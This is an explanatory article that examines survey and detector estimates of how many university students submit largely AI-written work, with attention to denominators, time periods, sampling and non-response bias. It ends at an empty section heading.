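# How many university students submit largely AI-written work: the estimates and how they were made

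## What the percentages count

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to produce new text on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology widely known, as a free research preview on 30 November 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). Its dialogue format let users ask for an essay and then ask for changes to it. OpenAI warned that the answers could sound plausible and still be wrong. In an account quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI's president said ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

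Students have long been able to pay ghostwriters for essays, but chatbots are faster and much cheaper. A chatbot can draft an essay or work through a set of problems immediately and, as Contractor and Reyes (2025) put it in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, "at near-zero marginal cost". Universities wanted to know how many of their students were handing in the results. A university can leave the matter to its disciplinary office if one student in fifty does so, but if one in three does, marks for take-home essays no longer measure much and the university may have to return to supervised exams. The figure also matters when a lecturer suspects a particular essay, because the suspicion is better founded in a course where generated essays are common.

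Turnitin, whose plagiarism-checking software many universities use, published figures from its AI detector in 2023, citing educators' sense of urgency and the public's interest (Kuykendall, *Turnitin AI Detection Rates*, 2023). A low figure could also be presented as good news. In *Provide or punish?*, Freeman concluded from a poll of 1,250 students for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, that universities had "so far prevented an epidemic of AI-based cheating".

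The published percentages run from about 3% to well over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people counted, not from the students' honesty or the quality of the research.

### One class, many figures

A student can use a chatbot to explain a concept from the lecture, summarise an article, suggest a topic, organise an argument, correct the grammar, rewrite a clumsy paragraph, draft a section or produce the whole piece. Work is *largely AI-written* when a language model generated most of its text, whether or not the student edited it afterwards.

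People disagree about when AI helps students and when it does the work for them. Contractor and Reyes asked 51 undergraduates and 50 college instructors whether AI mainly works with the student or does the work for the student in each of ten academic tasks. Only 62% said it works with the student when it explains a concept, which looks like the most innocent use on the list, and 22% said so for summarising a text.

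The table shows how this range affects a percentage. It sorts a hypothetical class of 100 students by the furthest step each took in the past year.

| Furthest step in the past year | Students | Went at least this far |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI for university work | 6 | – |
| Had a concept explained or a text summarised | 40 | 94 |
| Had AI correct or polish their own prose | 24 | 54 |
| Put generated sections into graded work but wrote most of it | 18 | 30 |
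| Handed in a mostly generated piece after editing it | 8 | 12 |
| Handed in a wholly generated piece without editing | 4 | 4 |

A newspaper could report that 94% of this class use AI for their studies, that 30% put AI text into graded work, or that 4% hand in essays they never touched, and be right each time. The share who submitted largely AI-written work is 12%. Real surveys have much the same shape: in Stephenson and Armstrong's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, also for HEPI, 94% of UK undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work and 12% had put AI text directly into it. (That 12% matches the invented class only by accident. A single pasted paragraph is enough to put a student in it.)

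### Behaviour, denominator, period, permission

Every figure depends on four choices, the most visible of which is the behaviour being counted. Small differences in how a survey words that behaviour matter. Contractor and Reyes found that 25.2% of the AI users at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, used AI for "writing essays". This item covers discarded drafts as well as essays submitted for a grade. Contractor and Reyes add that the figure may be low because students hesitate to have AI write for them, or hesitate to admit it.

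The denominator is the group of which the percentage is taken, usually either all students or only those who use AI. A YouGov survey of more than 1,000 UK undergraduates gives both. Among students who used AI for their degree, 5% had used it to create an entire graded piece and submitted it unedited, compared with 3% of all students. For entire pieces that the student edited first, the shares were 12% of users and 8% of all students. Some 14% of users and 9% of all students had done at least one of these, and adding those who had generated only sections raises the shares to 23% and 15%. The same survey could therefore be reported as showing 3% or 23%. The closest figure for largely AI-written work is 9% of all students, although it leaves out anyone who assembled most of an essay from separately generated sections. The gap between the two denominators depends on how many students use AI.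 In the YouGov sample 66% did, so each share of users is about one and a half times the share of all students. In the invented class, where 94 use it, the choice makes little difference, since 12 students are 12% of the class and 13% of the users.

The percentages also depend on the period a survey asks about. In the same questionnaire, Stephenson and Armstrong asked which AI tools students had used "this academic year" but what they had "ever" done when preparing assessed work. An "ever" figure can only grow as a group of students moves through a degree, and a third-year student has had far more chances to do something once than a first-year student who answers in December. If 12 members of the invented class handed in a largely AI-written piece in the past year, perhaps five did so this term and three on the latest assignment. A researcher could publish any of these numbers as the rate.

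The share of AI-written work can change quickly, even within one course. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) examined essays by 283 first-year humanities students at an Estonian university, who each wrote up to 13 short reflective pieces in the autumn of 2025. Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, labelled 28% of the essays overall as likely generated. The share rose from 8.5% for the first homework to 40.3% for the last. Pangram does not officially support Estonian, and the researchers tested it on only 25 human and 25 fully generated texts, all of which it sorted correctly, so the exact percentages call for some caution. A nearly fivefold rise within one semester is harder to attribute to detector error. The figures still come from a single course, with weekly low-stakes homework on which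 students could get full marks fairly easily.

The last choice is whether to count AI-written work or forbidden work. The 28% is an estimate of generated essays, not a cheating rate, because the Estonian lecturers had never expressly prohibited AI in the writing and it is unclear whether those students broke any rule. Elsewhere the rule can change from one assignment to the next. Fortune (2026) describes a scale that helps teachers set a level of AI use for each task. One assignment may allow none, another may allow brainstorming, and a third may require students to criticise an answer that AI wrote. Kuykendall noted in 2023 that some lecturers ask their students to use AI. Jha and Atif, two Australian academics, therefore warn in InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026) that a high detector score may reflect use that the student had openly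 disclosed.

Students can also cheat with AI without submitting AI-written text, for example by having a chatbot answer a multiple-choice quiz. *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (Chan and Brownell, Times Higher Education, 2026) makes this point about a survey of 95,000 US undergraduates published in *Science*. The survey asked whether students had submitted AI-generated content as their own, knowing that this might not be allowed. Chan and Brownell suspect that biology students appeared unusually honest partly because so much of their assessment is closed-ended. Other surveys cover any forbidden use, however minor. *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that 5.2% of habitual users at seven UK universities used generative AI "most of the time" or "always" when they knew they were not permitted to.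 A forbidden grammar check counts towards that figure as much as a forbidden essay.

Answers to any question about cheating also depend on students knowing the rules. Igor Chirikov, who led the *Science* study, told Kapoor in an interview for UC Berkeley that respondents "still had to recognize when their use was not allowed". Among the Middlebury students, 19% found the AI rules in their courses unclear.

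Suppose three of the 12 students in the invented class with largely AI-written work had their lecturer's permission, and ten other students broke a ban in a smaller way, such as by having AI polish an essay in a course that allowed no AI. Then 19% of the class cheated with AI, 12% submitted largely AI-written work, and only 9% did both.

### From papers to students

Survey percentages usually refer to students, whereas detector percentages refer to papers. Converting a share of papers into a share of students requires knowing how the AI-generated papers are distributed among students.

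Suppose each of the 100 students submits ten papers in a year, and 30 of the 1,000 papers, or 3%, are largely AI-written. The share of students who submit at least one such paper could be anywhere from 3%, if three students submit ten each, to 30%, if thirty students submit one each. If every paper independently has a 3% chance of being largely AI-written, the probability that a student submits none is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so about 26% of students would submit at least one.

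All three answers come from one identity:

share of students = (papers per student × share of papers) ÷ (average number of AI-written papers among students who have any)

If each student submits 10 papers and 3% of all papers are generated, the share of students involved is 3% if each of them generated all 10 papers, 10% if they averaged three, and 30% if each generated only one. A longer period widens this range. Over a degree with 40 papers, 3% of papers could still come from 3% of students, but if each paper had an independent 3% chance of being generated, about 70% of students would submit at least one. It would also be possible for every student to have submitted one.

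Journalists and companies often report a share of papers as if it were a share of students. When Turnitin reported that about 11% of papers contained at least 20% AI text, TechRadar's *It's official — millions of students are using AI to write their papers* concluded that "around 11% of the students were guilty", which also treats AI text as proof of guilt. Turnitin's July 2026 release is headlined *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate*, although the 19.4% figure it is based on is a share of submissions.

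University applications are a rare case where researchers could see several texts by each person. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. The programme required five essays and, from 2023, made applicants attest that they had not used generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, the detector GPTZero classed at least one essay as primarily AI-written for 56% of applicants. From that figure alone, the share of essays classed this way could be anywhere from 11%, if each of these applicants had one, to 56%, if each had five.

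In the two previous cycles, applicants with any AI-written essay had 2.32 of them on average. If the chance of each essay being AI-written were independent of the applicant's other essays, the average would be about 1.35 when 56% of applicants had at least one, and lower in those earlier years, when fewer did. So an applicant who used AI for one essay was likely to use it for another. If coursework follows the same pattern, the 26% in the example above is too high. But applicants write their essays for one purpose and probably within a few weeks, and students may use AI less consistently over a whole year of courses.

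### The methods

The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to ask students a *direct question* about whether they have done a particular thing, as HEPI and YouGov do. The researcher can name the behaviour exactly and distinguish an edited essay from an unedited one, but has to rely on students to admit to something that might get them expelled.

*Hypothetical questions* are easier to answer honestly because students don't have to admit to a past act. Contractor and Reyes had students rate how likely they would be to use AI under various policies, and 13.3% said they would be likely or extremely likely to use it under a ban. That figure measures intentions, and it covers AI use of any kind.

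In a *list experiment*, students report only how many statements on a list are true of them. A random half of the students get a list of harmless statements, and the other half get the same list plus one about cheating. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share who cheated, and no student's count reveals whether that student did.

*Detector counts* are based on actual submissions, sometimes millions of them, rather than on what students report, but they include the software's errors. Makers usually tune detectors to avoid flagging human writing, so the detectors miss some generated text. This is one reason Isley and colleagues think their own figure is probably too low.

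Some researchers use other evidence, such as misconduct records, hidden traps in assignments, gaps between coursework and exam marks, logs of what students type into chatbots, or vocabulary. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Mak and Walasek (2025), who tracked eight words associated with ChatGPT, including "delve", "crucial" and "intricate". Use of these words in student reports rose sharply between 2023 and 2024 and fell in 2025, possibly because students had learned to remove them.

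## The first surveys of 2023

Student journalists and websites for prospective students began surveying students about ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and university researchers followed in the spring. Most asked who used chatbots for coursework, but very few asked whether students had handed in what the chatbot wrote.

### The Stanford poll

The Stanford Daily's *Scores of Stanford students used ChatGPT on final exams, survey suggests* (2023) reports a poll that the student newspaper ran from 9 to 15 January on Fizz, a social media app that requires a Stanford email address. The poll drew 4,497 responses, though the reporters warned that this number "may be inflated". About 17% of respondents said they had used ChatGPT to help with their assignments and exams in the autumn quarter. The editors shortened this to "final exams" in the headline and "final assignments" in the line below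 it.

The reporters then wrote that "of those 17%" a majority had used ChatGPT only for brainstorming and outlining, and that "only about 5%" had submitted text directly from ChatGPT with little or no editing. They didn't say what the 5% was a share of. If they meant 5% of the users, that is 0.85% of all respondents, or about 38 people. If they meant 5% of all respondents, that is about 225 people, or 29% of the users. Both readings leave room for a majority who only brainstormed and outlined, so the figures are consistent with either. The first is more natural because it follows from the previous sentence, but the result could easily be misquoted as 5% of Stanford students.

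Both figures cover only the last weeks of the quarter, because students didn't have ChatGPT before then. They also leave out anyone who generated an essay and then edited it heavily. Some students may not have admitted using ChatGPT. In another Fizz poll, a majority thought that using it on assignments was or should be a violation of the university's Honor Code. People tend to under-report behaviour that others disapprove of or punish (*social desirability bias*), and a login tied to a university email address does little to reassure them.

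At least one person handed in unedited AI output. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, told colleagues about homework that contained the words "As a large language model trained by OpenAI".

### Two American panels

The next figures came from websites that help Americans choose a college. These sites paid online survey companies to find respondents, which is quick and cheap but produces a *convenience sample*, meaning people who were easy to reach and may not resemble students in general.

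On 18 and 19 January, Intelligent Magazine surveyed 1,000 students aged 18 to 25 at four-year US colleges. Of these, 46% had heard of ChatGPT, and 64% of that group had used it to help them complete a written assignment, which is 30% of the whole sample. Business Insider reported the 64%, about twice the figure for all students, and correctly described it as a share of the roughly 500 who knew of ChatGPT.

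Close to 60% of the users said they used ChatGPT for at least half of their written assignments, which would be 18% of all the students surveyed. This may have amounted to little generated coursework. ChatGPT was seven weeks old and the winter break fell in the middle, so half of a student's assignments may have been one essay out of two. "Help" could also mean anything from a list of ideas to a finished text.

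BestColleges asked a more useful question in March. Welding (2023), in *Half of College Students Say Using AI on Schoolwork Is Cheating*, reports that 43% of 1,000 undergraduate and graduate students had used AI tools. Half of those, or 22% of the sample, had used them on assignments or exams, and BestColleges asked this group how much of the work the AI did:

- 50% used AI for some parts but did most of the assignment themselves.
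- 30% used AI for the majority of the assignment.
- 17% had AI complete an assignment and turned it in with no edits.

These shares add up to 97%, so each student seems to have picked one answer. The last two groups make up 47% of the students who used AI for coursework. Social Science Space's *Survey Explores How College Students Feel About Using AI to Complete Coursework* (2023) reports that 216 students used AI for coursework in total, so about 101 had AI do most or all of an assignment, and about 37 of those 101 made no edits. That is 10% and 3.7% of all 1,000 respondents.

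The 10% is the closest figure from that spring to the prevalence of largely AI-written work, but it can include assignments that consist of equations or code, and Welding's wording also covers exams. The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is about 0.6 percentage points for the 3.7% and 0.9 for the 10%. Two standard errors either way give 95% intervals of roughly 2.5% to 5% and 8% to 12%. These intervals assume a random sample of all US students, but the 1,000 were not chosen that way.

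The two panels show how much the choice of respondents and wording can affect an estimate. Coursework use was 30% in January and 22% in March, even though ChatGPT was becoming better known. The gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. By late spring, survey results differed even more. Intelligent Magazine surveyed 1,223 students in May and again found that 30% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork that academic year. About six months after ChatGPT's release, SurveyMonkey found that 71% of college students had used AI to help with schoolwork, though 33% had done so only a few times. SurveyMonkey asked about AI in general, which explains some of the 41-point difference but probably not all of it.

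A repeated survey is a better way to measure change. BestColleges recruited another 1,000 students through the same company from 29 September to 5 October, and *56% of College Students Have Used AI on Assignments or Exams* (Nam, 2023) compared the two sets of results. The share of students who had used AI on coursework rose from 22% to 56% in under seven months. The autumn respondents were somewhat older, and older students reported more use, but age explains little of the rise because 52% of the younger generation also reported using it.

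Much of the new use may have been legitimate. In the autumn survey, 53% said they had been given coursework that required them to use AI, a surprisingly high share less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Some may have been inclined to say yes, but if the figure is accurate, using AI on an assignment had become a poor sign of cheating by October. Nam's article has no new figure for students who turned in AI work without editing it, so the two surveys can't show whether that share also rose from 3.7%.

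### Sweden, Germany and Cambridge

*Chatbots and other AI for learning* (Malmström, Stöhr and Ou, 2023), a much larger survey by university researchers, collected 5,894 responses from students across Sweden between 5 April and 5 May. The researchers spread the link through university networks and ran a paid campaign on Meta's platforms and, briefly, on LinkedIn. About 95% of respondents knew of ChatGPT, and 35% used it regularly.

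Malmström and colleagues took some of their questions from the BestColleges survey, but not the one about how much of an assignment the AI had done. They asked how often students used each of ten chatbots and whether they agreed with a series of statements. The most relevant statement was "Using chatbots to complete assignments and exams is cheating", and 62% agreed. This is an opinion that students could hold whether or not they had used chatbots that way themselves. The survey also found that 39% agreed that chatbot use was common among their fellow students, but this is secondhand and covers use of any kind.

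Von Garrel, Mayer and Mühlfeld surveyed students in Germany online from 15 May to 5 June for *Künstliche Intelligenz im Studium*. They wrote to 3,849 people who ran degree programmes at 395 German universities and colleges, asked them to pass the invitation on to students, and offered students a chance to win one of eight €25 vouchers. After they removed incomplete and ineligible responses, 6,311 remained. Of these students, 63% had used AI tools for their studies, and 49% named ChatGPT or GPT-4, the newer model behind it.

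With so many respondents, the standard error of the 63% is only 0.6 points. Selection bias is a larger problem. The invitation had "ChatGPT" in its subject line, which von Garrel and colleagues acknowledge may have attracted both staff and students interested in the topic. The sample also overrepresented Bremen, which has 1.3% of Germany's students but supplied 13% of the respondents. The University of Melbourne's *'A study buddy' that raises 'serious questions'* describes a small Australian survey from much the same weeks, in which almost half of 78 students had never tried generative AI.

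The German questionnaire also named DeepL, a translation program, as an example of an AI tool, so the 63% includes people who only translated articles. Von Garrel and colleagues drew up the list of purposes by asking ChatGPT what students in each field could use it for and sorting its answers into categories. One category, ticked by 24.8% of all respondents, combined analysing, processing and creating text. Students would have ticked it whether they had a paper summarised or had one written.

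A second German survey distinguished using AI tools for studies from using them at all. Hoffmann and Schmidt (2023), in *Vorläufige Kurzauswertung der bundesweiten Studierendenbefragung*, analysed 3,997 questionnaires that students filled in between 13 July and 20 August, when many were writing term papers. University writing centres and teachers of academic writing distributed the survey, and Goethe University Frankfurt, where the project was based, emailed it to all its students. Goethe students made up 43.5% of the respondents who named their university. Of all respondents, 66% had used a text-generating AI tool, and 74.4% of those had used one for their studies, which is about 49% of the whole sample.

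The English version of the questionnaire, *Shaping the Future of AI in Academic Writing* by Hoffmann, Grünebaum and colleagues, includes the item "Have you ever generated a complete text for a university course", followed by a reference to AI writing tools. Respondents could answer yes, no or not specified. Hoffmann and Schmidt report that 6.5% had done so.

The share of all respondents who had generated a complete text is probably either 3.2% or 6.5%. The online form skipped the question for students who said they had never used an AI tool or hadn't used one for their studies. If the 6.5% is a share of the roughly 49% who saw the question, it amounts to 3.2% of all respondents. But the same chart gives 24.7% for summarising literature, the most common purpose, which is oddly low for a group in which everyone had used AI for university work and could tick a dozen purposes. That figure would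 make more sense as a share of the whole sample, in which case the 6.5% is also a share of all respondents.

The question also differs from asking whether a student handed in largely AI-written work. A student who generated an essay out of curiosity and threw it away should answer yes, while one who pieced an essay together from separately generated sections could honestly answer no. Hoffmann and Schmidt took the 6.5%, together with users' strong agreement that they usually revise AI output, as a sign that students rarely use it uncritically. But a revised essay can still be largely AI-written.

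Students may also have under-reported their AI use. In an interview published as Goethe University Frankfurt's *Artificial intelligence has found its way into students’ writing*, Hoffmann said that most did not necessarily talk openly about using AI, especially to lecturers, because they feared the consequences. That fear may have somewhat affected their answers to a survey from the university's own writing centre, even if it was anonymous. On the other hand, they had less reason to hide their use than students under a ban would, because many German universities had no clear rules yet, and about 23% of respondents had been encouraged to use AI in at least one course that summer, about the same share as had been forbidden to.

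Cambridge's student newspaper, Varsity, ran a much smaller survey. *How much are Cambridge students using Chat GPT?* (2023) invited readers to complete an "anonymous form" by 19 April, which required them to log in with their university email address. In May, researchers in Vietnam tried a more private method, the list experiment.

Varsity's *Almost half of Cambridge students have used ChatGPT to complete university work* reports on a survey answered by more than 400 Cambridge students. Of these, 47.3% had used a chatbot to help with work for their degree, and almost a fifth had used one in producing assessed work such as coursework. The distinction matters because Cambridge students write many essays for small-group teaching that don't count towards their degree. The lower figure still includes every kind of help. Of the students who had online exams coming up, 7.3% planned to use ChatGPT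 during them, which the university had classed as misconduct. This figure measures intent, so it is closer to the willingness questions that researchers at Swansea University asked the same year than to a report of past behaviour.

### How 89% became a headline

Study.com, an online course and test-preparation company, published by far the highest figures of early 2023. District Administration, a US magazine for school leaders, reported that the survey covered more than 100 educators and 1,000 students across the country. According to Futurism, a technology news site, the students were all over 18. Of these students, 89% had used ChatGPT on homework, 48% for an at-home test or quiz, and over 50% to write an essay. Futurism's reporter found the numbers "so staggeringly high that we wonder about Study.com's methodology".

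Two survey results support that doubt. Only 46% of students in Intelligent Magazine's January survey had heard of ChatGPT, which limits how many could have used it. Study.com found that 82% of the college professors it polled were aware of ChatGPT, a smaller share than the reported share of students who had used it for homework.

It is also odd that only 22% had asked ChatGPT for an outline, less than half as many as had used it to write an essay. At Stanford and in the BestColleges survey, students used AI more often for part of the work than for all of it. Study.com's percentages may refer only to students who already used ChatGPT. Or people answering for a reward may have said yes to an opening question because they suspected that a no would end the survey. Either would push the figures far above the share among ordinary students.

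In August, a Fortune article, *ChatGPT can get you through college* (Hagy, 2023), dropped the essay figure's remaining qualifications. Near the beginning, Hagy wrote that most students relied on the chatbot for their papers, according to unnamed data. Several paragraphs later, she credited Study.com with the finding that more than half of students admitted to using it for an essay. Study.com's figure came from the company's poll of 1,000 respondents and covered anyone who had used ChatGPT to write an essay. Some may have tried it only once and not handed in the result, so the figure did not show that most students relied on it.

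### High schools

In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Education, researchers Denise Pope and Victor Lee described anonymous surveys of US high-school students in which the overall frequency of cheating had not risen since ChatGPT appeared. Lee also said there was no evidence that more students were having a chatbot write their papers, though he expected that this might change as students became more familiar with the technology.

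Pope and Lee's team asks students about particular acts, such as copying material word for word for an assignment in the past month, rather than whether they cheat. Respondents therefore don't have to decide for themselves what counts as cheating. Many of the university polls were not as well designed in this respect. Pope thought the answers were surprisingly honest and the reported rates, if anything, too low.

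But the total share of pupils who cheat can stay the same while their methods change. Suppose 60 of 100 pupils copied something last year, and the same 60 cheated this year, except that ten of them had ChatGPT write an essay instead of copying a friend's. The share who cheat stays at 60%, while the share with AI-written work goes from zero to 10%. Pope and Lee say many pupils already cheated, which leaves plenty of room for this kind of substitution. University students also write longer pieces at home, with less supervision, and their degrees depend on the marks. So the high-school results are a fair argument against the idea that ChatGPT suddenly made honest pupils cheat, but they can't show how common AI-written work is at universities.

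### The share who submitted generated text

Three of the university surveys separated AI-generated work from lighter AI help clearly enough for their results to be compared. The table shows their figures converted to shares of all respondents.

| Survey | What students reported | Published figure | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stanford Daily, January | Submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing | About 5%, probably of users | 0.9% (5% on the other reading) |
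| Welding, March | Had AI complete an assignment and made no edits | 17% of coursework users | 3.7% |
| Welding, March | Had AI do most or all of an assignment | 47% of coursework users | 10% |
| Hoffmann and Schmidt, July–August | Ever generated a complete text for a course | 6.5%, base unclear | 3.2% or 6.5% |

The share of students who used AI for coursework at all was 17% in the Stanford poll, 22% in the BestColleges survey and about 49% in the German one. Only a minority of these users reported handing in unedited AI work or generating a complete text. The rows can't be read as a trend, because the students, countries and questions differ. The 10% is the highest figure, probably mainly because it is the only one that clearly includes work students edited afterwards. It is based on about 101 people from a commercial panel, some of whom may have been talking about code or calculations.

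Fear of punishment would probably make all of these figures too low, while surveys that attract students who are keen on AI would probably make them too high. Nobody in 2023 had a second measurement of the same students to show which effect was stronger. More respondents would not have helped much without a better question. In the winter of 2023–24, the German research centre CHE surveyed 34,147 students at German and Austrian universities, more than twice as many as the Swedish survey and both German surveys of 2023 combined, and reported how intensively they used AI and for what purposes. By then most students in several of these surveys had used AI, but the best available figure for how many had let it do most of an assignment was still the one from March 2023.

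## Direct surveys from 2024 to 2026

By late 2023 some survey writers had begun to distinguish between uses of AI. They gave students a list of uses, from having a concept explained to pasting a chatbot's text into an essay, and let them tick all that applied. HEPI has put such a list to UK undergraduates three times, in surveys sponsored by Kortext, which sells AI study tools. Freeman based the first questionnaire loosely on the Swedish survey from earlier in 2023, but asked in more detail what students did with the text they generated.

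Students in each wave reported which of the listed things they had "ever done" when using generative AI to prepare assessed work. The table gives shares of all respondents, and its last row comes from a separate question about what students find acceptable.

| | November 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI for assessed work in any way | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| Had concepts explained | 36% | 58% | 61% |
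| Generated text and edited it before including it | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Generated text and edited it with a digital tool | 5% | 18% | 17% |
| Included generated text directly | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| Consider it acceptable to include generated text directly | 3% | 6% | 15% |

Students could tick several items, so the three rows about generated text can overlap. In December 2025 the share who had put any generated text into assessed work was between 25%, if everyone who ticked the other two items also ticked the first, and 54%, if nobody ticked more than one of the three. Students who submitted largely AI-written work are spread over all three rows. The 25% would include both students who generated a whole essay and then reworded it and students who took a single generated sentence and edited it.

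Similar survey items are easy to mix up, and HEPI has done so. In the executive summary of *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, Freeman (2025) wrote that 18% of students had included AI text "directly in their work", but in the main text he gave 18% as the share who had included AI text after editing it. Stephenson and Armstrong give 8% for direct inclusion in that wave. Comparing only the summaries would suggest a fall from 18% to 12%, when the share rose from 8% to 12%. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* described the 12% as students who put AI text into exam papers, although HEPI had asked about all assessed work.

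### The rise from 8% to 12%

HEPI gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. Applied to both figures, it would suggest that nothing need have changed, since the 8% could be 11% and the 12% could be 9%. But three points is the margin for a percentage near 50%. The standard error of a share p among n respondents is √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as p moves away from one half. For 8% of 1,041 students it is 0.84 points, and for 12% of 1,054 students it is 1.00. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

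√(0.84² + 1.00²) ≈ 1.31 points

The rise of four points is about three times its standard error, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 6.6 points. If nothing had changed, two random samples would differ by at least this much only about twice in a thousand times. The unrounded rise could be as small as three points, which would still be 2.3 standard errors.

Savanta, the market research company that ran the last two waves, also weighted the answers by gender, type of institution, year of study and similar characteristics, so that underrepresented groups counted for more. Weighting usually makes an estimate less precise than the formula suggests. It seems unlikely, though, that weighting made the standard error about 50% larger, which is what it would take to bring the four-point rise down to two standard errors.

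The earlier rise, from 3% to 8%, is more than five standard errors, but it is harder to interpret because HEPI changed several things. UCAS, the British university admissions service, ran the first wave with 1,250 undergraduates and weighted by age, sex, country and ethnic group. Savanta polled only full-time students. The wording may have changed too. The first report's chart labels the item "Use in assessment without editing", and the latest labels it "Included AI-generated text directly in a piece of assessed work". A student who pasted in a paragraph and corrected one word fits the second description better than the first. HEPI also added an item on structuring thoughts in the second wave and items on web searches and visual aids in the third, which gave students more ways to count as users.

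Because the question asks whether students have "ever" pasted in AI text, the share saying yes can rise simply because they have had ChatGPT for longer. In November 2023 the average student on a three-year degree had been at university with ChatGPT available for about eight months. By December 2024 this was nearly 14 months, and a year later it was only slightly more, because the third-years of 2024 had already had ChatGPT for almost their whole degree. If students had started pasting AI text at a constant rate, the extra months alone would have raised the first wave's 3% to about 5% in the second, and the second wave's 8% to only about 8.4% in the third.

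Students may also have become more willing to admit including AI text directly. Between the last two waves, the share who considered this acceptable rose from 6% to 15%, and the share who said the risk of a cheating accusation put them off AI fell from 53% to 42%. Both changes would make students more likely to paste in AI text as well as to admit it, and the survey can't separate the two effects. In the first wave, 5.5% of students aged 25 and over admitted including unedited AI text, compared with 1.8% of those aged 20 to 24, even though younger students generally used generative AI more. The older students may have done it more often, or they may just have been more willing to admit it.

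Stephenson and Armstrong point out that universities now encourage or require many students to use AI in assessments, so some of the increase may have been legitimate. The rise from 8% to 12% probably reflects a real change in what students report, but it is weaker evidence that cheating increased.

### Whole pieces and sections

YouGov's questions come closer to measuring largely AI-written work because they cover whole pieces. YouGov surveyed 1,027 home students in June and July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025). It asked whether they had used AI to "entirely create" a graded piece, and separately whether they had used it for sections of one.

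These categories overlap. While 3% of students had submitted a wholly generated piece unedited and 8% had edited one first, only 9% had done either, so about 2% must have done both. Similarly, 13% had generated sections and 9% whole pieces, but only 15% had done either, so about 7% had done both. Rounding could shift these overlaps by about a point. Times Higher Education wrote that "a further 8 per cent" had generated entire pieces and edited them, which could lead readers to add the 8% to the 3% and get 11%.

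Between 9% and 15% of the sample admitted to largely AI-written work, or between about 7% and 17% after allowing for chance error. The 9% who generated whole pieces all qualify. Only some of the other 6% may qualify, because they generated only sections, which ranged from a single introduction to most of an essay.

YouGov's headline finding was that one in seven students had "engaged in potentially cheating behaviour". This refers to the 15% of all students, around 150 people, who had generated sections or whole pieces. The share of *AI users* who had generated a whole piece (14%) is also one in seven, but that is only about 95 people.

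For each of these things, between 41% and 58% of the students who had done it called it unacceptable. Many students will evidently admit in a survey to something they disapprove of, so direct answers have some value. But they can't show how many others did the same without admitting it, which list experiments are designed to estimate.

HEPI's figures are considerably higher. In December 2024, at least 25% of its respondents had put generated text into assessed work, compared with 15% in YouGov's poll half a year later. Part of the gap comes from the questions, since HEPI's counts even a single sentence and YouGov's requires a section. But HEPI's respondents also used AI more: 88% had used it for assessed work, while only 66% of YouGov's had used it for their degree. *It is a temptation to get it to do the work…* (Gow and Illingworth, 2026) found that 30% of its 7,000 UK respondents did not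 use generative AI. HEPI's long list may remind students of occasional use that a general question misses, or Savanta may have reached unusually keen users. If only 66% of HEPI's sample had used AI, and those users had included generated text at the same rate, the 25% would fall to about 19%.

A US survey produced a figure close to YouGov's 9%. In the University of Michigan's *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 14% of the 799 students who used AI for writing said they had it produce an entire text, and 28% said they had it write a first draft. The 799 were 63% of those who answered the question about types of use, so about 9% of that group reported having AI produce an entire text. The match with YouGov may be a coincidence, because the survey did not specify that students handed the text in, it was distributed by lecturers who volunteered to pass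 it on to their own classes, and 40% of respondents came from the university's business school.

Boston University's *Many BU Students Study with ChatGPT. A Few Admit Cheating with It* describes a survey by Dima Ghalili, an undergraduate there, in which 8% of students said they had put text from ChatGPT word for word into academic work without crediting it. The question was narrower than in most other surveys, which also count students who acknowledged using the chatbot. Ghalili sampled only 38 students, so the 8% is about three people, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 21%.

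### Students who don't answer

Ghalili could have narrowed that interval by surveying more students, but a larger sample does not reduce *non-response bias*, which occurs when the people who ignore a survey differ from those who answer it.

For *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, Delphino (2025) invited an entire class of about 120 students in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech to take an anonymous survey about generating code with AI. To make cheating as easy as possible to admit, the survey was short, required only clicks, and asked students whether they knew someone else who had broken the rules before asking about their own conduct. It then asked how many times they had used AI to generate code for assignments "when it was not allowed by the professor", rather than whether they had.

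The response rate was 52%, and Delphino had 49 usable responses after removing incomplete and ineligible ones. Of these 49 students, 40 had generated code with AI at some point, and 14 of those 40 (35%) had done so when it was forbidden. Delphino reports this as 28% of all valid respondents.

That percentage leaves out about 71 members of the class. The true share of the 120 students could be anywhere from 12% (14 students), if none of those 71 broke the rule, to 71% (85 students), if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about why they didn't take the survey. Students who had cheated may have avoided a survey about cheating, while those with no interest in AI may have had little reason to open it.

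Delphino concluded that students "are not shy" of admitting this kind of misconduct in anonymous surveys, but the survey supports this only for the 14 students who admitted it, not for those who answered "never" or didn't respond. Only one of the 15 students invited to an interview gave one. The 28% is also a poor guide to AI-written work because it concerns code, and most of the students who admitted forbidden use had asked AI to fix bugs.

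National polls have the same problem, though it is harder to see. HEPI's descriptions of its methods give no response rate, and weighting can't substitute for one. Suppose men are 43% of students but only 30% of respondents. The pollster can count each man's answer 1.43 times to correct the balance between men and women. But if men who paste in AI text are more likely than other men to skip the survey, it will still underestimate how common the practice is among men, whatever weight their answers get.

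### What students count as cheating

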